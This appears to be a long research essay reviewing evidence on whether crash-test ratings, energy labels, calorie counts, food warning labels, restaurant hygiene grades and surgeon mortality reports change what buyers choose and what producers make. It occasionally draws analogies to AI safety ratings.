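An 11 percent increase is surprisingly large given how few buyers seem to check ratings. Honest John's *Have Euro NCAP ratings had their day?* reports a British survey in which only 18 percent of new-car buyers said they would look at the Euro NCAP rating. Nearly three in four thought all modern cars should meet the highest safety standards. They may care about safety but assume someone has already taken care of it. Most American buyers recognise the government's stars, but NHTSA found in consumer research that most did not realise the stars were on the window sticker.

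If only 18 percent of Texan buyers had known about an award, and everyone else had chosen as before, those 18 percent would have had to become about 61 percent more likely to buy the winning model (0.11/0.18), which seems too large an increase. Many people probably learned of the award from an advertisement, a review or a salesperson without looking it up.

Visits to the institute's website fit this explanation. In *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages*, Brumbelow compared visits in 2015 with sales of 160 models. His fitted curve implies about 42,000 views of the ratings page for a model that sold 100,000 cars. Even if each view came from a different buyer, most buyers would not have seen the page, though other websites also publish the ratings.

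The people who did look were often interested in brands known for safety. Volvo's pages had 180 percent more views than expected from its sales, while pages for GMC, which sells pickups and large SUVs, had 70 percent fewer. Brumbelow could not tell which visitors later bought a car, and some were probably checking one they already owned.

Buyers also seem to use the award and ignore the details behind it. Liu and colleagues studied monthly US sales from 2013 to 2017 and found that cars with an award sold better. Once they accounted for the award, a car's average grade in the separate tests made no detectable difference to sales. Their estimate implies that an award raises sales by about 36 percent, three times as much as Duong and Scott found. But they did not control for each test result, so their figure probably includes some sales that came from the cars being better, not from the award.

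### What carmakers changed

Carmakers' response is easier to see. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?*, a 2014 conference paper, reports that they redesigned unusually many models in 1995, apparently to prepare for the frontal crash tests the institute began that year. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better than older ones, but results improved steadily with later designs.

Carmakers also responded to the small overlap test. When it began in 2012, about 10 percent of cars earned a good grade and 40 percent got a poor one. Over the next four years, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good grade. By 2023, virtually every car the institute tested earned a good grade.

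Carmakers make some small changes to win an award. Hyundai altered the rear seat-belt buckles of its Palisade SUV in November 2025, and IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick+ award only to Palisades built after the change.

Carmakers have a good financial reason to seek high safety ratings, even if most buyers never look at one. Liu and colleagues estimated that recognition as a safe car was worth a median of $48 million in profit over a model's first two years on sale, before subtracting the fixed costs of improving the model. If they overestimated the effect on sales, they also overestimated the profit.

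The redesigns seem to have saved lives, though it is hard to say how many. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that in frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction for cars rated acceptable was nearly as large, at 11 percent.

One difficulty is that careful drivers choose safer cars. Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made people who drove cars with an award about 22 percent less likely to die. The institute adjusted for drivers' demographics and counted only people who had already crashed, which should remove some of this bias. But careful drivers may also crash at lower speeds, so some bias could remain.

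The 2014 conference paper avoids much of this problem by comparing cars by when their makers redesigned them rather than by their ratings. It links the designs that followed the 1995 tests to a 10 percent fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions by 2011, about a fifth of the total fall. This estimate is more believable than Duong and Scott's, which is that an award cuts the risk of death in a collision by an impossible 160 percent.

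### Cars built for the test

Until 2017 IIHS rated cars for small overlap crashes only on the driver's side, because many cars carry no front passenger. Its *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating for protecting the driver. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger. Three of the others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

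The institute had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side so that they could improve more models quickly. But some had reinforced only that side, much as American nursing homes seem to have gamed their ratings. The institute then began to rate passenger protection, and by 2023 virtually every car it tested earned a good grade on both sides. A weakness can therefore persist until the rater tests for it. Makers responded much less to Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests, which measure harm to people outside the car.

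Makers also design cars to score just above a threshold. In the institute's side-impact test, a good grade for the car's structure requires the pillar between the front and rear doors to stay at least 12.5 centimetres from the centre of the driver's seat, and a slightly larger distance earns no extra credit. Liu and colleagues found that many cars only just met this requirement.

The choice of test affects which crashes a car handles best. *A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* points out that carmakers have a reason to design for the government's 35-mile-per-hour frontal test, although about 98 percent of frontal crashes in the US happen at lower speeds. Testing at 35 miles per hour may still be reasonable because high-speed crashes are more dangerous, but the car that does best at that speed may not do best at 20.

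### When nearly every car gets top marks

As cars improve, a fixed rating scale gradually stops being useful for comparing their safety. By 2015 the vast majority of American cars had five stars, and the Consumer Federation of America (2015) complained that buyers could no longer pick out the safest. When every car has five stars, the rating cannot shift sales from one car to another, and makers have little reason to improve further, except to avoid selling the only car without five stars.

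Cars with the same top mark can still differ considerably in safety. Liu and colleagues estimated how likely a typical driver was to die in each model. Their estimate for the average car without one of the institute's awards was 9.95 deaths per million cars each quarter. Among cars with an award, the middle half ranged from 6.8 to 8.5, and the safest had 5.5.

In one study's simulation, showing buyers a precise score instead of an award reduced driver deaths by 7.4 percent if prices and designs stayed the same, and by 5.2 percent once prices adjusted. The simulation assumes that buyers would respond to the score as strongly as they respond to an award. But the same study found that buyers ignored the more detailed grades already available, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

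The institute instead keeps the award and makes it harder to win. When it added a requirement for protecting rear passengers in 2025, the number of winners at the initial announcement fell to 48, from 71 a year earlier, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners* (2025). The number rose to 84 by the end of the year, partly because makers had modified some cars midway through the model year. IIHS raised the requirements again in 2026, and 63 cars had qualified by March.

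The government can't change its tests as easily. Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* explains that NHTSA must first follow a lengthy process and let the industry comment. But frequent changes make it harder for buyers to compare awards from different years, and a car can lose its award, and some of its sales, without becoming less safe.

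## Do energy labels change which appliances people buy?

As with safer cars, much of the benefit of an efficient appliance goes to the buyer. An efficient refrigerator lowers its owner's electricity bill even if the owner doesn't care about the climate. Energy labels show a running cost, a pass mark or a letter class, so researchers can compare how buyers respond to each format.

US federal rules require the EnergyGuide label on major appliances. It shows a model's yearly energy use, its estimated yearly running cost at national average energy prices, and the running costs of similar models.

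Energy Star is a pass mark that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created in 1992. Makers can choose to put it on any model that meets the requirement. To qualify from 2008 to 2014, a full-size refrigerator had to use at least 20 percent less electricity than the law allowed. The EPA and the Department of Energy finalised a transition plan for the programme in September 2026, according to *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026).

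The European Union's label sorts appliances into letter classes, originally from A to G.

### Which buyers use which label

Houde's *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018) covers refrigerators that a large American retailer sold between 2008 and 2011. The EPA tightened the Energy Star requirement in April 2008, and about half the models on the market lost the label although the models themselves had not changed, so Houde could compare sales of the same refrigerator with and without the label. On average, the label was worth about $30 to buyers with household incomes under $50,000 and $57 to those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

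Those averages combine three kinds of buyer, whom Houde distinguished by how sales shifted when prices, electricity rates and marks changed:

| Household income | Follow electricity cost | Follow the mark | Follow neither | Value of the mark to those who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

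The amounts in the last column are surprisingly high, given that they exclude the value of the electricity saved. In 2008 the average refrigerator with the mark used 68 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average one without. At the average price of 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, that saved less than $8 a year, or about $138 over 18 years. Middle-income buyers who followed the mark would have paid three times as much for the mark alone. Houde suggests they may have enjoyed buying something green, or assumed that a refrigerator with the mark was better in other ways.

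Houde did not ask buyers what they had looked at, so the exact shares depend on his model. He also estimated that if makers kept offering the same refrigerators, buyers would be a few dollars better off without Energy Star, because the mark distracts some of them from more accurate cost information. But this estimate leaves out any pleasure people take in owning a product with the mark.

Newell and Siikamäki (2014) ran an online survey of hypothetical purchases, varying whether people saw the Energy Star mark, letter grades or carbon emissions. Houde reports that they too found that the mark had a large effect and that people would pay more for it than they could expect to save.

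A running cost on a label gives buyers more information, but the figure can be wrong for many of them. A typical room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida, yet the EnergyGuide label shows the same figure in both. In *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014), 2,440 Americans made three hypothetical choices between air conditioners. Some saw costs based on national averages, and others saw costs for their own state.

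Showing people cost figures for their own state hardly changed the average efficiency of the models they chose. But people chose more efficient models in states where appliances cost more to run and less efficient ones where they cost less, which cut the lifetime cost by an average of $10 per appliance. Right afterwards, most participants did not know whether the costs they had seen were national or local. Buyers seem to take published numbers at face value, so raters can't expect them to adjust the numbers to their own circumstances.

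### When staff have to explain the label

People usually replace a water heater in a hurry after the old one breaks, and they often rely on the salesperson's advice. *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure* (Allcott and Sweeney, 2014) describes an experiment with more than 20,000 callers to an American retailer. An Energy Star gas water heater cost about $645, compared with $420 for a standard one, according to the research centre J-PAL. Lower gas bills gave buyers a return of 13 to 18 percent a year on the extra money, but only about 3 percent of the retailer's water heater sales were Energy Star models.

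For randomly chosen calls, the researchers instructed sales staff to explain the savings, offer a rebate of $25 or $100, or do both. On some calls, staff could also earn $25 for selling an Energy Star model, ten times their usual bonus for a sale.

Explaining the savings had no measurable effect on sales, partly because staff followed the instructions on only about a fifth of calls, mostly with customers who already seemed interested. After adjusting for this, Allcott and Sweeney could rule out a gain of more than 4.9 percentage points among people buying a model with an Energy Star equivalent.

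Financial incentives worked better. The $100 rebate and the $25 bonus together raised the share of callers who bought an Energy Star model by about 4 percentage points, from less than 1 percent. Few callers got this combination, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In a follow-up survey, 52 percent of buyers said they had bought an Energy Star water heater, but only 2.1 percent had. Confusion was probably not the main reason so few bought one, though. Most buyers had heard of Energy Star, the average buyer overestimated how much it would save, and those who knowingly chose a standard model mostly blamed the price.

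### The European reset of 2021

As appliances improved, the EU added the classes A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to get. After 2014, minimum standards barred the sale of new refrigerators rated below A+. Even the least efficient new refrigerator in a shop therefore had an A+ and a green label. Ratings were concentrated at the top of the scale, as they had been for cars.

On 1 March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G for refrigerators and several other products. It deliberately left class A empty at first and expected few models in B and C. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) tracked refrigerators and freezers at nine online retailers in four countries. Of the models with new labels, 3 percent were in classes A to C, 12 percent in D, 34 percent in E, 46 percent in F and 6 percent in G. The EU had also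 changed how it calculated efficiency, so models that had shared the old A++ rating could get different new letters, mostly E or F.

In *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences for top-rated appliances*, Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021) tested the change in advance with 1,099 Germans. Participants imagined that their refrigerator had broken and made six choices, each between two replacements. One group saw the old labels, another saw the new ones, and a third saw both.

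| Refrigerator | Old label | New label | Value above the worst class, old label | Value above the worst class, new label | Predicted share, old label | Predicted share, new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A+++ | B | €331 | €564 | 37% | 53% |
| Middle | A++ | E | €116 | €116 | 31% | 26% |
| Worst | A+ | G | – | – | 32% | 22% |

The new label made people value the best refrigerator €233 more relative to the worst one, although neither refrigerator had changed. The new scale put them five classes apart instead of two, and coloured the worst one red instead of green. The extra value disappeared when people saw both labels, perhaps because they dismissed the conflicting information.

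So buyers respond to the letter on the label as well as to the performance it represents. A rater can change how attractive a product looks by changing the scale, and a C+ for an AI company may look good or bad depending on the grades other companies get.

Participants in the experiment weren't spending their own money. Faure and colleagues also assumed that every A+++ refrigerator would become a B, but some became a C, D, E or F. The effect on real sales should therefore be smaller than in the experiment.

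Böning and colleagues found that real purchases moved in the expected direction after the change. The share going to models in classes F and G fell by about 10 percentage points, but no other group of classes had a statistically significant gain. These results are preliminary, and the researchers did not know which label each buyer saw. Pandemic lockdowns may also have changed who shopped online.

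*How Effective are Energy Labels?* (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025) is the most thorough evaluation. It analyses refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. It estimates what buyers would pay for each letter on the label, after accounting for size, brand and other features, and compares that amount with the average electricity cost of refrigerators with that letter.

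Under the old labels, German buyers would pay €186 more for an A+++ refrigerator than for an A++ one, and the A+++ would save them €232 in electricity over 15 years. Under the new labels, they would pay €201 more for a D than for an E, exactly what they would save. But they would pay another €138 for a C, which would save only €18 more than a D. Some of that €138 may be for features that the researchers couldn't measure. Each class also contains refrigerators of different sizes, so a particular buyer's savings may differ from these averages. Even so, buyers don't seem to value each class simply by the electricity it saves.

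Overall, buyers gave somewhat more weight to running costs after the reset. Belgians went from treating a euro of future electricity costs as if it were 34 cents to treating it as if it were 47. The figure rose from 55 to 60 cents in Germany and from 38 to 42 in France, but fell from 82 to 79 in Poland.

To isolate the labels' effect on buyers, Doganoglu and colleagues simulated putting the new labels on the refrigerators on sale in February 2021, a month before the reset. In the simulation, the average electricity use of the refrigerators people bought fell by 0.7 percent in France, 1.8 percent in Belgium, 1.9 percent in Poland and 2.2 percent in Germany. The actual average fell by more over the next two years, but the researchers do not credit the labels with that decline. The EU had also tightened its minimum standards on the day of the reset.

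These effects are modest compared with the 16-point gain for the best refrigerators in the German experiment. A likely reason is that shops had very few refrigerators in the top classes, so few people could buy one even if the label made it more attractive.

Removing the worst products would have saved much more electricity. In another simulation, Doganoglu and colleagues replaced every F and G refrigerator with one that met the standard for an E. Average electricity use fell by between 9.6 percent in Germany and 15.5 percent in France, although prices rose by 6.4 to 9.4 percent.

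### Refrigerators designed to just qualify

Those estimates leave out any improvements manufacturers might make to get a better letter. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, compared the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the market from 2003 to 2010 and found that American manufacturers had responded strongly to Energy Star. Most models either just met the legal minimum or just met the Energy Star requirement.

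Energy Star required refrigerators to exceed the legal minimum efficiency by 10 percent, then raised this to 15 percent in 2004 and 20 percent in 2008. The EPA usually announced a change a year ahead, and makers introduced models that met the new requirement in the same year. They soon stopped making many of the models that had lost the label. But few refrigerators were much more efficient than Energy Star required, unless a stricter requirement was coming.

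Makers had little reason to exceed the mark's requirement. A refrigerator that used 25 percent less electricity than the law allowed got the same mark as one that used 20 percent less, so buyers who relied on the mark could not tell them apart. Refrigerators with the mark sold for 1 to 6 percent more, so makers and retailers gained from qualifying. Houde also notes that makers may hold back more efficient designs to keep the EPA from tightening the requirement.

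A letter scale gives makers several thresholds to aim for, and an empty top class gives even the leading maker a reason to improve. But an improvement too small to reach the next letter doesn't change the label. If the label shows running cost, makers can benefit from any improvement, but only among buyers who use that figure. In Houde's earlier study, those buyers were about a third of the poorest group and just over half of the richest.

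## Which food labels and hygiene grades change what people buy?

People replace a refrigerator perhaps once every ten or fifteen years, but they buy food almost every day and often choose it in seconds. Researchers have closely studied calorie counts on menus, labels on the front of packages, and hygiene grades in restaurant windows. All three mainly concern the buyer's own health and describe something a customer can hardly judge by looking at the food.

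### Calorie counts on menus

In 2008 New York City began requiring restaurant chains to show the calories in each item on their menus, at least as prominently as the price. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) measured the effect on more than 100 million purchases at Starbucks. The study compared the chain's New York shops with those in Boston and Philadelphia, where it did not post calories.

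Average calories per purchase fell by 6 percent, from 247 to 232. Calories from food fell by 14 percent, mostly because people bought fewer items, while calories from drinks hardly changed. The reduction lasted for the ten months the researchers could observe. Regular customers who had averaged more than 250 calories per purchase cut that average by 26 percent.

Customers' earlier beliefs probably explain the difference between food and drinks. Bollinger and colleagues surveyed customers in Seattle and San Francisco before Seattle introduced a similar rule. About three-quarters overestimated the calories in the drink they had just bought, and about three-quarters of those who had bought food underestimated its calories. Posted calorie counts would therefore usually make drinks look better than customers expected and food look worse. Seattle's rule exempted the pastry case, so Starbucks posted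 calories only for drinks there, and the rule had no significant effect on the calories people bought.

This explanation leaves open why people who learned that their drink had fewer calories than they thought didn't order a larger one. They may have cared more about taste, which customers in the survey rated above calories.

Starbucks is only one chain, and its data can't show whether customers ate more later in the day. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) reported a smaller effect in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, which pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They estimated that calorie labels lead people to choose 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal, or 1.8 percent, and were confident that this effect was real. People may also eat 35 fewer calories, but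 the evidence for that is much weaker.

England has required food businesses with at least 250 employees to post calories since April 2022. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, surveyed 6,578 customers as they left pubs, cafes, restaurants and other outlets before and after the rule took effect. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimated that purchases contained 11 more calories under the rule (95 percent confidence interval from 27 fewer to 50 more). This result makes the 47-calorie reduction suggested by an earlier Cochrane review look unlikely, but it is still compatible with a reduction of 11 calories.

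Only about 7 percent of customers said they used the calorie information. The share who noticed it rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent, but only 22 percent of those who noticed it said they had used it. If only these customers changed what they bought, each would have had to cut nearly 160 calories to lower the average purchase by 11.

Polden and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the increase in noticing may have had other causes. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy in out-of-home food* had one and found that noticing rose by only 4.8 percentage points more in England than in places without mandatory labelling.

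*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also found no evidence that people bought fewer calories, but the study could not have detected a small change. Its best estimate, based on purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people, was a reduction of 96 calories per person per week, with an interval from a reduction of 471 to an increase of 280. People had been buying about 2,350 calories a week outside the home, so a 1.8 percent cut would have been only 42 calories.

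A fifth of the English businesses covered by the rule showed no calorie information, and only 15 percent met every guideline. But some changed their food. Kalbus and colleagues cite research that found large British businesses cut an average of 9 calories per menu item. That is about as large as the reduction Clarke and colleagues expect from customers' choices, and it also affects customers who never read the calorie counts.

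### Labels on the front of packages

Since 2016, Chile has required a black warning label, shaped like a stop sign, on packaged food that exceeds a set limit for sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. A product gets one label for each limit it exceeds.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) examines how warning labels affected purchases of breakfast cereal. Shoppers moved from cereals with warnings to cereals without them, and most of the shift involved products that people had wrongly believed to be healthy. Shoppers already know that a chocolate cereal contains sugar, but they may be surprised by a warning on a granola that looks healthy.

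Manufacturers also changed their recipes, and many products ended up just below a limit, much as refrigerators had clustered at the Energy Star requirement. Barahona and colleagues estimated that the warnings made consumers better off and that the new recipes added to the benefit. The same law restricted advertising labelled products to children, so the warnings may not be the only cause of these changes.

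France's Nutri-Score gives each product a coloured letter, from a green A to a red E. Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested it against three other labels in *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in 60 French supermarkets. Nutri-Score worked best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14 percent, but it did not reduce purchases of the least healthy ones. The overall nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5 percent.

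The four labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies. Laboratory participants have little to do except look at the products, and the label is often the most obvious difference between them, whereas shoppers have habits and a budget and may be distracted. Experiments in which people choose between AI systems may exaggerate the effect of a safety label for the same reason.

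### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant a grade card at its next inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card with its numerical score. The county had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results.

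Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used tax records to follow the revenue of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors came at random times, so the study could use restaurants still waiting for their first hygiene grade card as a comparison group. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A instead of a B was worth roughly $13,000 a year.

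Some cities in the county let restaurants decide whether to display the card. In those cities, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 percent, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not come yet, although in theory they should have suspected a bad grade.

Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent where restaurants had to display their grade cards, but part of the improvement was probably not real. Scores were distributed smoothly before the cards were introduced, but afterwards a large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked some violations to avoid giving restaurants a B. By the end of 1998 about 70 percent of restaurants scored above 90, so an A no longer distinguished a restaurant from most others.

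### Did the grades prevent food poisoning?

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illnesses with other digestive disorders. They concluded that mandatory grade cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent.

This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 percent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

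Ho and colleagues argue that the end of a salmonella outbreak caused the drop. In the mid-1990s contaminated eggs, apparently mostly from one large ranch, made people ill across Southern California. Egg producers then introduced stricter safety measures, and cases fell throughout the region. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell just as far:

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
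|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, yet the estimated effect was as large as the one in Los Angeles.

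They also found a flaw in the original regression. After grading began, the logarithm of food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. The logarithm of other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The effect of grading is the difference between the two comparisons:

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) ≈ 0

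But the original regression assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With Southern California as the control group, it therefore compared both Los Angeles figures with a single average change of −0.05. This made the fall in food-borne illness and the rise in other illness both seem specific to Los Angeles, and produced an apparent effect of −0.28, or a reduction of about 24 percent.

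Correcting this flaw alone does not remove the effect. Compulsory grades still appear to cut admissions by about 18 percent if the comparison remains with all of California and the list of illnesses stays the same. The effect stops being statistically significant when Ho and colleagues compare Los Angeles with Southern California, or when they add campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, to the list.

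Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stand by their conclusion. They agree that the decline in Los Angeles is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but it is pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggest that the new rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

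The outbreak is a more convincing explanation. Salmonella cases fell by 41 percent in Orange County in 1998 and by 20 percent in Los Angeles, so Los Angeles's rule would have had to help Orange County more than Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also found no significant effects on neighbouring counties. Winston was therefore right to suspect another cause for the fall in illness, although the cause was regional and not the national trend he had proposed.

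Restaurant grades may still prevent some illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that the better methods can't reliably detect even a large effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the cases. They did not re-examine the revenue findings, so their work does not weaken the evidence that customers responded to the grades.

### Why some labels have more effect

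Customers respond more when they see the information while they are still choosing. San Francisco already required restaurants to post their hygiene scores on the premises, but by the time customers are there, many have more or less decided to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed the scores online, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. Yelp then added an alert for restaurants with poor scores only, and intentions fell by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that had received an alert also became less likely to get a second one. The city's scores were already public, so the response came from how and where people saw them. The study measured intentions rather than meals sold.

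Labels also change purchases more when there is a good alternative nearby. Posting calories did not change Starbucks' revenue overall, but revenue rose by about 3 percent at shops within 100 metres of a Dunkin' Donuts, which had to post its calories too. Bollinger and colleagues think some people saw the calorie count for a doughnut and went to Starbucks for coffee instead. Cereal buyers in Chile can switch even more easily, by choosing another box on the same shelf. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can change to another app almost as easily.

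Labels seem to have larger effects when they correct a mistaken belief than when they confirm what people know. Bollinger and colleagues followed 884 customers who bought from Starbucks both in New York and in places that did not post calories. After New York began requiring calorie posting, these customers also changed what they bought in the other places, so they had apparently learned something rather than just responded to a reminder on the menu.

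But a rating can also leave people with false beliefs. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, asked 1,149 Californians what San Francisco's hygiene scores meant and offered a bonus for accurate guesses. Participants greatly underestimated how likely restaurants scoring between 71 and 85 were to have a serious violation. Nearly every restaurant scored above 70 and 59 percent scored above 90, so a score of 80 was lower than most, even though it sounds respectable on a scale from 0 to 100.

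Kim and Martin estimated that people would be willing to pay an average of $2.87 less for a meal if they understood the scores correctly. Telling them how the city's restaurants had scored lowered what they were willing to pay by 81 cents of that $2.87. These estimates come from answers to hypothetical questions, so the exact amounts matter less than the direction.

A simple label can provide most of the benefit of a more complex one. Benjamin Vatter, an economist at the Stanford research institute SIEPR, studied the star ratings of Medicare Advantage, a programme of private health plans for older and disabled Americans. He designed a better rating using a model of how customers and insurers respond to the stars. In SIEPR's *What's behind that five-star rating?* (2023), he reports that a single pass mark would achieve 94 percent of the benefit of the best design he found. More than half of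 the best design's benefit would come from insurers improving their plans. About 63 percent of existing plans would miss that design's two-star threshold, but he expects that only about 27 percent would still miss it after insurers responded.

The measures combined in the score mattered more than the number of grades. The government's stars depended heavily on how well plans managed chronic illness, while customers cared more about access to good hospitals. Vatter warns that customers may ignore a score based on things they don't value, leaving insurers little reason to improve it. An AI safety grade could have the same problem if it averages a company's whistleblowing policy with the risk that its agent will delete a customer's files.

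## Do patients choose surgeons by their published results?

People who need heart surgery have strong reason to care how many of a surgeon's patients die, so if they don't use published death rates, it can't be because they don't care. They also can't learn much from experience or word of mouth because, as Dranove and Jin point out, people rarely buy open-heart surgery.

Most of the evidence concerns coronary bypass surgery, which uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. New York State published hospitals' death rates for this operation in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. It still rates hospitals, and its newest report covers 2023 and 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Pennsylvania Report Explores Cardiac Procedures, Inpatient and Outpatient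 Volume Data*.

### How risk adjustment works

A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who doesn't. Risk adjustment corrects a score for the difficulty of the cases a provider takes on. New York collects data on about 40 conditions for each bypass patient, such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. It then estimates each patient's chance of dying in hospital, p, with a logistic regression:

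log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic of the patient, and each b is how much that characteristic raises the risk across the state. Adding up p for all of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, which is how many would have died if the hospital had performed like the state average. The published rate is then:

risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × state's average death rate

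Suppose that 3 percent of bypass patients die across the state, and that two hospitals have these results:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 500 | 500 |
| Observed deaths | 15 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 8 |
| Unadjusted death rate | 3% | 2% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.25% | 3.75% |

Hospital B has fewer deaths but does worse after adjustment, because its patients were much healthier. Its two extra deaths could easily be bad luck, so New York flags only hospitals whose results differ from the state average by a statistically significant amount.

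The adjustment covers only what hospitals record. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes, while the surgeon can see that one of them is far frailer. The reports also come out late. New York published its results for 1999 in September 2002.

### Few patients used the reports

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied New York's ratings from 1989 to 2002 and found that patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by picking a top performer. In December 1990, the risk-adjusted death rates of 18 hospitals in the New York City area ranged from 2.1 to 6.5 percent. But Jha said there was "no real evidence" that patients chose top performers, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings*.

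*Use of Public Performance Reports* (Schneider and Epstein, 1998) surveyed people who had recently had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania. Only 12 percent knew about the state's report before their operation, and fewer than 1 percent said ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice.

Patients often rely on a cardiologist to recommend a surgeon, so the reports could have influenced patients' choices through cardiologists instead. But *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) cites a 1996 survey of New York cardiologists that found the reports had little effect on their recommendations.

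### Bad news moved some patients

Hospitals with poor results lost some patients. In *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004), Cutler, Huckman and Landrum followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999. A hospital performed about five fewer bypass operations a month, a drop of roughly 10 percent, in the year after the state first flagged it for high mortality. The estimates for later years were similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Hospitals that the state flagged for low mortality gained no detectable business.

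Flagged hospitals performed about 15 percent fewer operations on patients with a below-average risk of dying, and just as many on high-risk patients. Healthier patients may have had more time to look for another hospital. But surgeons at the flagged hospitals may also have chosen to operate less, so patients going elsewhere may not explain the whole drop.

Dranove and Sfekas (2008), in *Start Spreading the News*, explain why such effects are hard to find. As with calorie counts, published death rates should change choices only when they surprise people. In their model, a patient's new opinion of a hospital is a weighted average:

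new opinion = λ × reputation + (1 − λ) × published score

Suppose λ is 0.75 and a hospital's reputation is one standard deviation above average. If its published score is equally good, opinion doesn't change. If its score is one standard deviation below average, opinion falls to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1), or half a standard deviation above average. A researcher who looked only at the score would expect every hospital with a good score to gain patients, including those whose reputations were already as good.

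Dranove and Sfekas estimated the reputations of the 18 New York City hospitals based on where patients went before the first report, after accounting for travel time. These reputations were only weakly correlated with the published scores (0.11). The scores alone did not significantly affect where patients went in 1991, but the gap between a hospital's score and its reputation did.

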